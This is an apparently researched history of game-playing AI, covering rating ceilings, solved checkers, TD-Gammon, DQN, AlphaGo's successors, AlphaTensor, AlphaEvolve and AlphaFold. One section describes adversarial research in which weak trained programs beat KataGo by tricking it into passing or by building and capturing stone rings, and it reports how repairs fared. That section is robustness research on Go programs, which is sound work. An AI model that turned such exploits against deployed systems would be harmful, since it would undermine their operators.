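Regan points out that draws may set a ceiling on ratings. Suppose an engine could draw at least 90% of its games against any opponent, including a perfect one. It would score at least 45%, so no opponent could score more than 55% against it, which corresponds to a lead of just 35 points. If it could be sure of drawing only half its games, the ceiling would be about 190 points above its rating. Nobody knows how often today's engines would draw with a perfect player. A rating list can therefore flatten because there is little room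 left to improve at chess, because the opponents are all too good at drawing, or because programmers have run out of ideas, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

On small enough boards, researchers can directly measure how far a program falls short of perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) did this with the connection game Hex, for which a perfect program exists on boards up to nine by nine. It set perfect play at zero on the rating scale, so every other program's rating showed how far below that it was. Chess has no such reference point, but checkers has had something close to one since 2007.

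### Checkers runs out of room

In 1963, more than four decades before checkers was solved, Arthur Samuel's learning program won a single game against a capable player. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reports that people hailed the result as a triumph for AI, and that retellings exaggerated it until some claimed the game had been solved.

Jonathan Schaeffer's group began work on the checkers program Chinook in 1989. The world champion, Marion Tinsley, had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He narrowly beat Chinook in 1992, but illness forced him out of the 1994 rematch and he died eight months later, so no match ever settled which was the better player. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living player. In 2007 the group proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

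Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, too many to examine one by one, so the group worked from both ends of the game. It first calculated the correct result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all, by starting from the simplest endings and working backwards. Another program searched forward from the opening until it reached positions in this database. To prove that a player can always draw, the search has to consider every move by the opponent but only one good reply to each, so it could skip most positions and took roughly 10^14 steps.

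The group stopped in 1996 because the remaining calculation was too hard, and resumed in 2001 once computers had improved. It then took a month to recompute a database that had originally taken seven years.

Chinook can now draw against any checkers opponent, so no future program can beat it, however much money or computing power anyone adds. But the proof covers good play from the start of the game and need not show how to win after an opponent blunders, so a program that never loses could still get better at beating fallible players and raise its rating against them. Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess, which has about the square of the number of positions in checkers, to remain unsolved for a long time.

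### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

Go programs also kept improving after AlphaGo. ELF OpenGo, an open reconstruction of AlphaZero's method, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. KataGo, another open-source program trained by self-play, overtook it and became the strongest program the public could download. Yet in 2022 researchers trained much weaker programs that beat KataGo almost every time.

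Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, changed one feature of the usual training by having the attacking program play a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself. The attacking program learned only from its own side of the games, and it used KataGo's network to predict replies when it looked ahead. It started from random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

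A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker's first trick was to get KataGo to pass while it was behind under the strict scoring rules used for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but the researchers easily blocked it by restricting when KataGo could pass.

They then trained a new attacker against the repaired version of KataGo, and it found a much more serious flaw. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until one move before the capture. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

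Examining more positions helped KataGo only a little against the attacker, which plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, already enough to play far better than any human, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million positions a move, which would take a good home computer over an hour, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

People can use the attack in ordinary play, without a special program or unlimited practice against a frozen opponent. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo player on a public server. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones. Other people have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs.

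KataGo's developers began fixing this weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original attacker could hardly win a game, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested longer training of this kind and two other fixes. In one, they trained an attacker, then trained KataGo to resist it, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program around a transformer, a different design of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness.

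| Repair | Positions examined per move | Games lost to a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The others were all variations on the ring. Humans find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but each one worked against the repaired programs.

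The repairs made some attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games after the nine rounds won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions a move. But as of June 2024, new attackers could still exploit the programs produced by all three repairs. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since games against an equal opponent with the same blind spots are unlikely to expose them.

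No set of Elo ratings fits these results. A 97.3% score would put the attacker about 620 points above KataGo, which is far above the best professionals. But amateurs beat the attacker, so its rating must also be below theirs. The results are circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a single number per player can't represent that. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that researchers have found such circles among Go programs and in human chess, and that adding near-copies of a player to the pool can also distort everyone's ratings. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) reports, however, that for many players of real games, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, which is why rating lists usually get the order about right.

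A rising rating therefore means a better expected score against the opponents on the list, with the openings and time limits that the testers chose. It does not measure how close a program is to perfect play, and it is a poor guide to how the program would do against opponents who set out to find its weaknesses. For example, the version of KataGo with its passing error fixed never lost to the passing trick in 1,000 games, but it won only 461 of 1,000 games against the unrepaired version when both used search. A rating based on that match would have put the repaired version about 27 points below the unrepaired one.

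## Why did TD-Gammon's success take so long to spread beyond backgammon?

Backgammon programs also kept improving after their milestone, but the method behind it was slow to succeed elsewhere. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by self-play and came close to the best human players. Researchers soon tried the same approach on chess and Go, mostly with poor results. A related method did not attract similar attention until 2013, when DeepMind used it to learn Atari video games. Backgammon may have been unusually easy for the method, so that success there misled people about it, or the method may have been sound but needed other things that did not exist yet.

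### What Tesauro built

In backgammon, two players race their pieces in opposite directions along a track, moving as the dice allow. A player who lands on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the far end. Each turn has 21 possible dice rolls and about 20 legal moves for each roll, so a program can't look many moves ahead the way chess programs do and has to evaluate positions well.

*Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (Tesauro, 1992) describes a network trained to judge backgammon positions. Its 198 inputs recorded where the pieces stood and whose turn it was. These fed a middle layer of up to 40 units, and the outputs estimated each side's chances of winning. The program scored the position that each legal move would produce and chose the move with the best score.

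A game usually lasts 50 to 60 moves, and only the end shows who won, so it is hard to tell which moves deserve the credit. Temporal-difference learning gets around this by treating the network's next estimate as a provisional answer for its current one. If Y(t) is the estimate after move t, the rule is:

change in weights = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × [g(t) + λg(t−1) + λ²g(t−2) + …]

Here g(t) is the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would change the estimate Y(t). The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and λ sets how strongly the adjustment also applies to earlier positions. Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7. Suppose the estimate of White's chances rises from 0.50 to 0.60 in one move. The earlier estimate now looks 0.10 too low, so the rule adjusts the weights to raise it. The rule also raises the estimate for the position before that, with the adjustment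 scaled by 0.7, and the one before that, scaled by 0.49. After the last move, the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) replaces the next estimate.

The network started with random weights and chose the moves for both sides. Its first games could last thousands of moves. After 200,000 games, which took two weeks on a workstation, the largest network won 66.2% of its games against Gammontool, a commercial program that human experts would beat about 75% of the time. An identical network trained on a large collection of expert moves won 59.4%. The self-taught network also matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had won the 1989 computer championship.

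That was still only strong intermediate play. To go further, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-built inputs, which described things experts look for, such as the strength of a blockade or the chance that the opponent will hit a lone piece. Every numbered version of TD-Gammon used these inputs, and version 2.0 also had more training and a short search. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that, against leading players, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

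The TD-Gammon network that started with only the rules was an intermediate player, and the one that played like a master had help from human knowledge. Later accounts often merge these two stages. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), for example, describes a program that learned entirely by self-play and reached a superhuman level. The stronger network's match results support near-parity with the best humans, although one leading player, Kit Woolsey, thought its judgement of positions was far better than his own. Experts also changed how they played some opening rolls because of its analysis.

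Stronger backgammon programs soon followed. Galperin (1994), in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, took a network trained in a similar way to TD-Gammon and had it play out many games from each candidate move before choosing. This version beat the original network 75% of the time. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, says that Snowie and GNU Backgammon improved on TD-Gammon's algorithm and reached superhuman play by the late 1990s or early 2000s.

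### Would a cruder method have worked?

*Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, a 1996 paper by Pollack and Blair of Brandeis University, tested how much of the program's success was due to temporal-difference learning. They used a network much like Tesauro's, with 197 inputs, 20 middle units and 3,980 weights, all of which started at zero, but replaced the learning rule with trial and error. A program added small random changes to the current champion's weights and played the changed network against it. If the challenger won enough games, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the challenger's.

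The step was small because a poor challenger can win a few games with lucky dice. For the same reason, the networks played games in pairs, with the same dice and the order of play reversed. At first a challenger had to win three games out of four. As the champion improved, challengers began to succeed more often and the champion's play started to drift, so Pollack and Blair raised the requirement to five out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000.

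After 100,000 generations, Pollack and Blair's champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a public program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences, and their best players won about 45%. They thought this roughly matched Tesauro's 1992 networks. They concluded that temporal-difference learning had not been essential, and that the main causes of TD-Gammon's success were self-play and the dynamics of backgammon. A self-taught player can get stuck by playing the same kind of game repeatedly. In backgammon, the dice keep producing new positions, draws are impossible, and a lucky roll can rescue a player who is losing.

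Tesauro had never tested his 1992 networks against PUBEVAL. He now did so, and published the results in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (Tesauro, 1998).

| Training method | Middle units | Games won against PUBEVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes, usual result | 20 | about 40% |
| Random changes, best result | 20 | 45% |
| Random changes, Tesauro's repeat of the experiment | 20 | up to 41% |
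| Temporal-difference learning | 10 | 50.7% |
| Temporal-difference learning | 20 | 55.7% |
| Temporal-difference learning | 40 | 60.2% |

Tesauro's method beat the best result from random changes even with half as many middle units. With equal numbers, he put the gap at 400 to 550 points on an internet backgammon server's rating scale, roughly the difference between an average player and a world-class one. A percentage point of win rate corresponds to far more rating points on that scale than on the chess scale. He called strong conclusions about why TD-Gammon had worked "unwarranted".

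Tesauro also suggested that the cruder method had failed to learn how a piece's value depends on the rest of the board. PUBEVAL uses linear formulas, which give a piece on a certain point the same value wherever the other pieces are. A network with a middle layer can learn this dependence, so it ought to beat PUBEVAL. In Tesauro's repeat of the experiment, however, the weights stayed so small that the network behaved like a linear formula.

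The reply refutes the claim that the two methods reached similar strength, but backgammon may still have made learning unusually easy. Tesauro had himself argued three years earlier that the dice helped by creating variety and by making a player's chances change smoothly between similar positions. He had also found that in its first few thousand games, his network learned a linear strategy that already beat typical human beginners. Pollack and Blair's network seems to have got about as far as such a strategy can go, while Tesauro's went on to learn more. Tesauro guessed that in chess or Go, a linear strategy based on the raw board might play much worse than a beginner.

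Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, softened the claim, granting that temporal-difference learning gave some advantage. When they repeated their original run ten times, only one player was competitive, but all ten were competitive once the requirement for challengers rose in response to how often challengers won. They also played out positions from their champion's games and found that, as long as the two sides could still hit each other's pieces, each side's chance of winning usually stayed between about 15% and 85%. A learner therefore nearly always had something to gain or lose from its next move. In many other tasks, an early blunder settles the result, and the learner learns nothing from later moves.

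### The attempts at Go and chess

Go was hard for the method. Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski, in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go* (1994), first copied Tesauro's design almost directly for a small nine-by-nine board, adding some random moves to provide the variety that dice give backgammon. The network needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak public program.

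They then redesigned the network to suit Go. It applied the same small set of weights across the whole board (convolution), so it could recognise a pattern anywhere. It also predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, which gave it much more feedback than the final result alone. The new network had fewer than 500 weights and narrowly beat Wally after 3,000 games of self-play, about 220 times fewer games than before. Another version trained against Wally and then against Many Faces of Go, a commercial program. After 3,000 games, it could reliably beat Many Faces of Go set to a low playing level. The redesign made learning much more efficient, but even conventional Go programs at the time played barely better than human beginners.

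Chess had different obstacles, because a small change on the board can turn a winning position into a losing one, and neural networks are poor at learning such abrupt differences. Thrun, in *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* (1995), therefore gave his program NeuroChess 175 hand-designed features in place of the raw board. It learned from grandmaster games and self-play, aided by a second network trained on 120,000 expert games. NeuroChess won about 13% of its games against the public program GNU-Chess when both looked two half-moves ahead, and 11 of 2,400 games when GNU-Chess looked four half-moves ahead.

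Training on a mixture of games gave NeuroChess at least one bad habit. Grandmasters usually move the queen to the centre only when it is safe there, so the program learned to associate a central queen with winning and brought its own queen out at once. More self-play fixed this but took much longer. The network also took about a hundred times as long as a simple formula to judge a position, which left less time for search.

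Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (2000), in *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences*, had more success by replacing the neural network with a linear formula. Their program, KnightCap, searched ahead, scored positions with the formula, and applied Tesauro's kind of update to the position at the end of the best line it found. In 308 games over three days, KnightCap's rating on an internet chess server rose from 1650 to 2150, roughly the level of a human master.

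Unlike Tesauro's first network, KnightCap started with sensible values for the pieces and met a wide range of opponents. A version that trained by self-play for 600 games scored only 11% against the one that had learned online. Another version started with every piece valued as a pawn, and after more than 1,000 online games its rating had risen only from about 1250 to 1550. The learning rule had transferred to chess, but self-play from scratch had not. Baxter and colleagues wrote of a "lingering disappointment" that nobody had repeated the backgammon result in chess, Go or Othello.

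The method had some use outside board games. Pollack and Blair mention work on controlling lifts and scheduling jobs, though they describe reinforcement learning's success in other areas as limited.

### What had changed by 2013

Mnih and colleagues recall that these early disappointments led to a widespread belief that TD-Gammon's approach worked only in backgammon. Researchers also had a theoretical reason for caution, because some had shown that related learning rules could make a neural network diverge, meaning its estimates keep getting worse instead of settling down. Most work then turned to linear formulas, which were easier to keep stable.

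The DeepMind team returned to neural networks with a program called DQN. For each possible joystick action, the network estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting for a little less. It learns by moving each estimate towards this target:

target = reward received now + γ × highest estimate for the next situation

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. As in TD-Gammon, a later estimate serves as the provisional answer for an earlier one.

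DQN's convolutional network read the last four screen images directly, whereas Tesauro's best players had needed hand-built inputs. Convolutional networks had recently been very successful at image recognition, and DQN used the graphics-processor code behind AlexNet.

To keep training stable, DQN stored its last million experiences and learned from random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Without it, a program learns from a stream of nearly identical moments, and its current behaviour determines what it sees next. If it starts to favour moving left, most of its experience will come from the left of the screen, which may reinforce that preference. Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence in any of their experiments, but they had no proof that the method was always stable.

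DQN used the same network design and learning algorithm for seven games, with one setting changed for Space Invaders because the original value made the lasers invisible to the program. It beat all earlier learning methods on six of the seven. The human scores below are an expert's median scores after about two hours of playing each game.

| Game | DQN's average score | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
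| Breakout | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 28,010 |

The program was weakest at games that reward long-term planning. The result clearly showed that the method transferred, but each of the seven games had its own separately trained network, so no single network could play them all.

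### Misleading or incomplete?

TD-Gammon's success did not mean that self-taught programs would soon master chess and Go, and Tesauro had warned against that inference in 1995. He had doubts about both games, and he also pointed out that a program can practise a board game without limit, while in a field such as finance it may have only a fixed stock of past data. People who decided that the method suited only backgammon had good evidence that the game was a favourable case, but they wrongly took the failures of small networks on slow computers as proof that the method would fail elsewhere.

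Some of the best evidence that the method lacked complements comes from backgammon itself, because the game has stayed the same. *PureTD* (Strehl, 2026) used essentially Tesauro's procedure to train a network by self-play alone, without expert inputs. The network has 563,000 weights, about 70 times as many as Tesauro's largest of 1992. Its training uses several modern techniques, including one that Tesauro had suggested in 1992, averaging over all 21 dice rolls to compute the target. Without looking ahead, the program plays substantially better than GNU Backgammon looking one turn ahead. The developers of three other recent engines also tried self-play, but they reached a plateau and had their networks learn from GNU Backgammon instead, so the details of training evidently still matter.

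The Atari result is weaker evidence about chess and Go. Like backgammon, the Atari games run quickly, and most of them give points often, so a learner gets plenty of feedback. In Go, neural networks did not reach the top level of play by self-play until AlphaGo's successors combined them with tree search.

Two of DQN's main ingredients already existed by 1994. Schraudolph and colleagues used convolution for Go that year, and Mnih and colleagues trace experience replay to a 1993 report on robots. Computing power was probably the tighter limit. DQN trained on ten million frames and chose an action on every fourth one. At one update per action, that comes to at least 2.5 million updates, or 25 hours at DQN's rate of 50,000 updates in about 30 minutes. If computers doubled in power every two years, they were about a thousand times slower in 1993, and the same training would have taken nearly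 three years for each game.

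## What grew out of AlphaGo?

AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with deep neural networks that, like DQN's, learned from reward. In later programs DeepMind removed parts of the design a few at a time, so it is possible to see which parts the successes depended on. DeepMind also applied the method to problems outside games, where it needed more changes.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can try every sequence of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo used two networks to reduce the search. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, so the search can focus on a few promising moves. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game.

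DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong players in 160,000 games from an online server. The network predicted 57% of moves correctly in positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best result from any other group. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, learned from the results, and eventually beat the original in more than 80% of games. DeepMind trained the value network on games played by this stronger copy. It used only one position from each of 30 million games because a network trained on whole games memorised the outcomes instead of learning to judge positions.

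During a match AlphaGo runs thousands of simulations from the current position. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest total on this formula:

total = Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average evaluation so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5. The part after Q is a bonus that is large for moves the policy network recommends and shrinks as the search tries them.

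Suppose the search has run 100 simulations, of which 79 tried move A, 19 tried move B and two tried other moves.

| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.40 | 79 | 5 × 0.40 × 10 / 80 = 0.25 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 19 | 5 × 0.20 × 10 / 20 = 0.50 | 0.60 |

The next simulation tries B because AlphaGo has explored it much less than A, even though A has the better average. When the simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo takes the mean of the value network's estimate and the result of a game that a very fast, cruder policy plays to the end. If the value network gives −0.40 and the fast game ends in a loss (−1), the evaluation is −0.70. That lowers B's average to 0.06 and its total to 0.54, so the following simulation goes back to A, whose total is still 0.55. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often, which here is A.

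Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo with parts switched off to measure what each contributed. On one machine, the full program had a rating of 2890, which fell to 2416 without the value network and to 2177 without the fast games. The policy network with no search rated 1517, well below the rival program Crazy Stone at 1929. Brundage's statement that AlphaGo outplayed all existing programs without its tree search therefore looks too strong.

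Human games still seemed valuable at this stage. AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger copy trained further through self-play. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a wider variety of good moves.

### Removing the human games, the Go and the rules

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also merged AlphaGo's two networks into one, removed the fast games, and gave the network only the positions of the stones instead of hand-designed inputs.

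The main new idea was to use the search as a teacher. After a search, the share of visits each move has received is usually a better guide than the network's own probabilities. Training therefore adjusts the network to make this quantity as small as possible:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here v is the network's prediction of the result and z is the actual result. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the probability from the search, and the sum runs over all moves. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.) The first term is zero when the network predicts the result exactly, and the second is smallest when p equals π for every move. A better network then improves the next search, and the cycle repeats.

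AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go over three days and 4.9 million games, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on four of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, while the older program used 48. DeepMind also trained a version of AlphaGo Zero with a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games, and this version beat AlphaGo Master, which had defeated Ke Jie.

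In DeepMind's internal tournament, the version that played Fan Hui in October 2015 was rated 3144, the version that beat Lee 3739, AlphaGo Master 4858 and AlphaGo Zero 5185. That is a gain of about 2,000 points in two years. Ratings among such closely related programs probably exaggerate the gain, but it is hard to attribute to a one-time increase in hardware, because the later versions played on much less hardware. If anything, progress at Go was faster just after the milestone.

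Little of this can be credited to removing the human games as such. When Silver and colleagues changed the network design but kept the training data fixed, switching to a residual network, a newer design from image recognition, added over 600 points, and merging the two networks added around 600 more. However, the team also trained a network of the new design on human games, and the self-taught program beat it after less than a day of training.

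AlphaGo Zero still contained assumptions about Go. It treated a rotated or mirrored board as equivalent to the original, which is correct in Go but not in chess, where pawns move in one direction. It also assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss, and DeepMind had tuned its search settings for Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which removed all three. DeepMind used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the one that controls random exploration, which it scaled to each game's usual number of legal moves.

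Besides beating Stockfish, AlphaZero beat the leading shogi program, Elmo, with 90 wins, 8 losses and 2 draws. At Go, it beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, so removing the special treatment of Go had evidently not made AlphaZero worse at the game.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, which sounds less remarkable given how much hardware it used. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. Unlike KnightCap, AlphaZero didn't need sensible starting values or human opponents, but it had a far larger network, a search that improved the training targets and many more training games.

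The last step was to remove the rules from the search. AlphaZero's search used them to work out the position after each imagined move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which does all three with a model it learns for itself.

MuZero's model has three parts. The first converts the board or screen into a set of numbers. The second takes those numbers and an imagined action, and produces a new set of numbers and a predicted reward. The third uses any such set to estimate which actions are good and how well things will turn out. Training is based only on how accurate the predicted rewards, actions and outcomes are. The sets of numbers don't have to depict the board or screen, so the model can leave out whatever doesn't matter for planning.

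MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Unlike AlphaZero, it could also learn Atari games, where the program isn't given the rules it would need to search ahead. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, its median over 57 games was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program. But it scored below the human on six of the games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and it scored zero compared with the human's 4,753.

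MuZero plans without being given the rules, but it still practised in real games, where software enforced the rules, supplied the legal moves in the actual position and reported the result. For each Atari game, it played through 20 billion frames, more than ten years at normal speed. Search during play helped less in Atari than in Go. Go play kept improving with longer thinking time, while in Atari extra simulations stopped helping at around 100, and the trained network did well with almost no search. Search was still useful during Atari training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced search-based training with a method like DQN's on Ms. Pac-Man, the same network learned more slowly and reached a much lower score.

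The method transferred from Go to chess, shogi and dozens of video games, but all three programs needed a separately trained network for each game.

### Matrices and sorting as games

DeepMind applied the method outside games by turning other problems into games. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) presents AlphaTensor, which looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Computers do this constantly, including inside every neural network. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. His method can be used twice on 4×4 matrices, first by treating each matrix as four 2×2 blocks and then by multiplying the blocks themselves the same way. This takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications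 instead of 64. The method can be repeated more times on larger matrices, which saves a larger share of the multiplications.

AlphaTensor's game starts from a three-dimensional block of zeros and ones that records which products of entries contribute to which part of the answer. Each move subtracts a simple pattern that corresponds to one multiplication. The player loses a point per move and tries to reach a block of all zeros in as few moves as possible. Any game that reaches all zeros gives a correct multiplication method, so no one needs to check it separately.

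The program kept AlphaZero's core, which is a network that suggests moves and predicts results, a tree search that uses the network, and training on the program's own games. But AlphaZero needed changes to work on this problem. A position in this game can have more than 10^12 possible moves, where Go has a few hundred, so the search had to sample moves instead of listing them. DeepMind also replaced the network with a transformer, the design behind language models, and added artificial training examples. It made each example by adding random patterns together to form a block, which is easy and gives a problem with a known answer, whereas breaking a given block down into simple patterns is very hard. Training on a mixture of these examples and real games worked much better than training on either alone.

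AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method. This works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which has uses in computing. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 one from 80 to 76. Combining its methods improved the record for more than 70 larger sizes. One trained network handled all sizes up to 5×5, and Fawzi and colleagues report that learning several sizes together improved its results.

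AlphaDev, a similar system, wrote very short sorting programs. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as a game in which each move adds one basic processor instruction. After each move, the computer runs the unfinished program on test lists. The reward depends on how correct the output is and how short or fast the program is. Three numbers have so few possible orderings that the tests can cover them all. AlphaDev again used an extended form of AlphaZero with a transformer, and added a separate part of the network to predict speed.

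AlphaDev sorted three numbers in 17 instructions instead of 18, and five numbers in 42 instead of 46. For four numbers, it matched the existing 28. Its programs for lists of varying length ran about 4% to 6% faster than the human benchmarks. These gains are small, but the sorting routines went into a standard programming library with several million users, and software calls such routines constantly. In chess, by contrast, AlphaZero beat the best program without losing a game. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev removed a few steps from procedures that experts had been improving for decades, so there may not have been much left to remove.

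### A language model in place of self-play

AlphaEvolve has a similar purpose and name but works quite differently. The user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any solution (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Google's Gemini language models then read some of the best attempts so far and suggest changes to the code. The system runs and scores each changed program, then stores the good ones to include in later requests to the models. DeepMind calls this evolutionary because programs vary and the higher-scoring ones survive.

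AlphaEvolve retains none of AlphaGo's main parts. It has no value network, no Monte Carlo tree search and no network that learns by playing. Its knowledge of what to try next comes from general-purpose models that had already learned to write code. Novikov and colleagues trace the design to FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that also combined a language model with evolutionary search. The subject matter and the automatic score are what AlphaEvolve has in common with AlphaTensor.

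AlphaEvolve nevertheless outperformed AlphaTensor at the task AlphaTensor was built for, finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. It improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes and found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. AlphaTensor's method used 47, but AlphaEvolve's works for complex numbers, which include all real numbers. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

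Other groups soon took up the approach. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three open-source systems of this kind that appeared after AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Google began offering AlphaEvolve to business customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025).

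The automatic loop still needs human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that specialists using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. A scoring program that omits a requirement will give high marks to useless answers. In Go, by contrast, the rules already define what counts as winning.

### Was AlphaFold part of the legacy?

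In his March 2026 retrospective, Hassabis counted as part of AlphaGo's legacy AlphaFold, AlphaProof, AlphaEvolve, Gemini and an "AI co-scientist" whose agents debate hypotheses. He said that AlphaEvolve searches through code just as AlphaGo searched for moves. That is a fair description of both programs, but Deep Blue also searched for moves, so by the same standard AlphaGo would be its descendant. His claim that the co-scientist builds on AlphaGo's principles of search and reasoning is similarly loose.

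AlphaFold is the most important case because it has had the largest effect on science. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence. Since 1994, researchers have tested such predictions in a contest called CASP, held every two years. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains that entrants receive sequences and predict the shapes while laboratories determine them by experiment, and independent assessors then compare the two. Accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and entrants still could not accurately predict the shapes of difficult proteins.

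AlphaFold first entered CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, in 2018. CASP ranks groups by adding up z-scores, which measure how far each prediction is above or below the average entry. For the hardest category that year, where entrants had no similar known structure to copy, *Before and after AlphaFold2* gives AlphaFold's total as 52.8 and the runner-up's as 36.6. In 2020, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1. The two years used different sets of proteins and different totals, so the scores are not comparable, but the lead over second place clearly grew, from about 1.4 times the runner-up's score to more than 2.6 times.

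DeepMind did not enter the CASP protein structure prediction contest in 2022, but many of the leading groups built on AlphaFold 2, whose code it had released. AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024 and extended the predictions from proteins to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs.

None of AlphaFold's success in 2018 or 2020 came from AlphaGo's method, because neither version used self-play or tree search. The first AlphaFold used a convolutional network to predict the distances between parts of the protein chain, then adjusted a model of the protein step by step until it fitted them. AlphaFold 2 used transformers in two parts, one to work out which amino acids interact and another to place them in space. It fed its output back in three times to refine it. Both versions learned from structures that laboratories had already determined.

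AlphaFold's central ideas came from biology. *Starting at Go* recounts that by about 2010 researchers were turning from physics to statistics. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as proteins evolve, so comparing related proteins gives clues about which ones touch. Known structures of similar proteins also helped. Machine learning came last and mattered most, because it made much better use of both sources. AlphaFold and AlphaGo both use deep learning, but AlphaGo's developers had borrowed it from image recognition.

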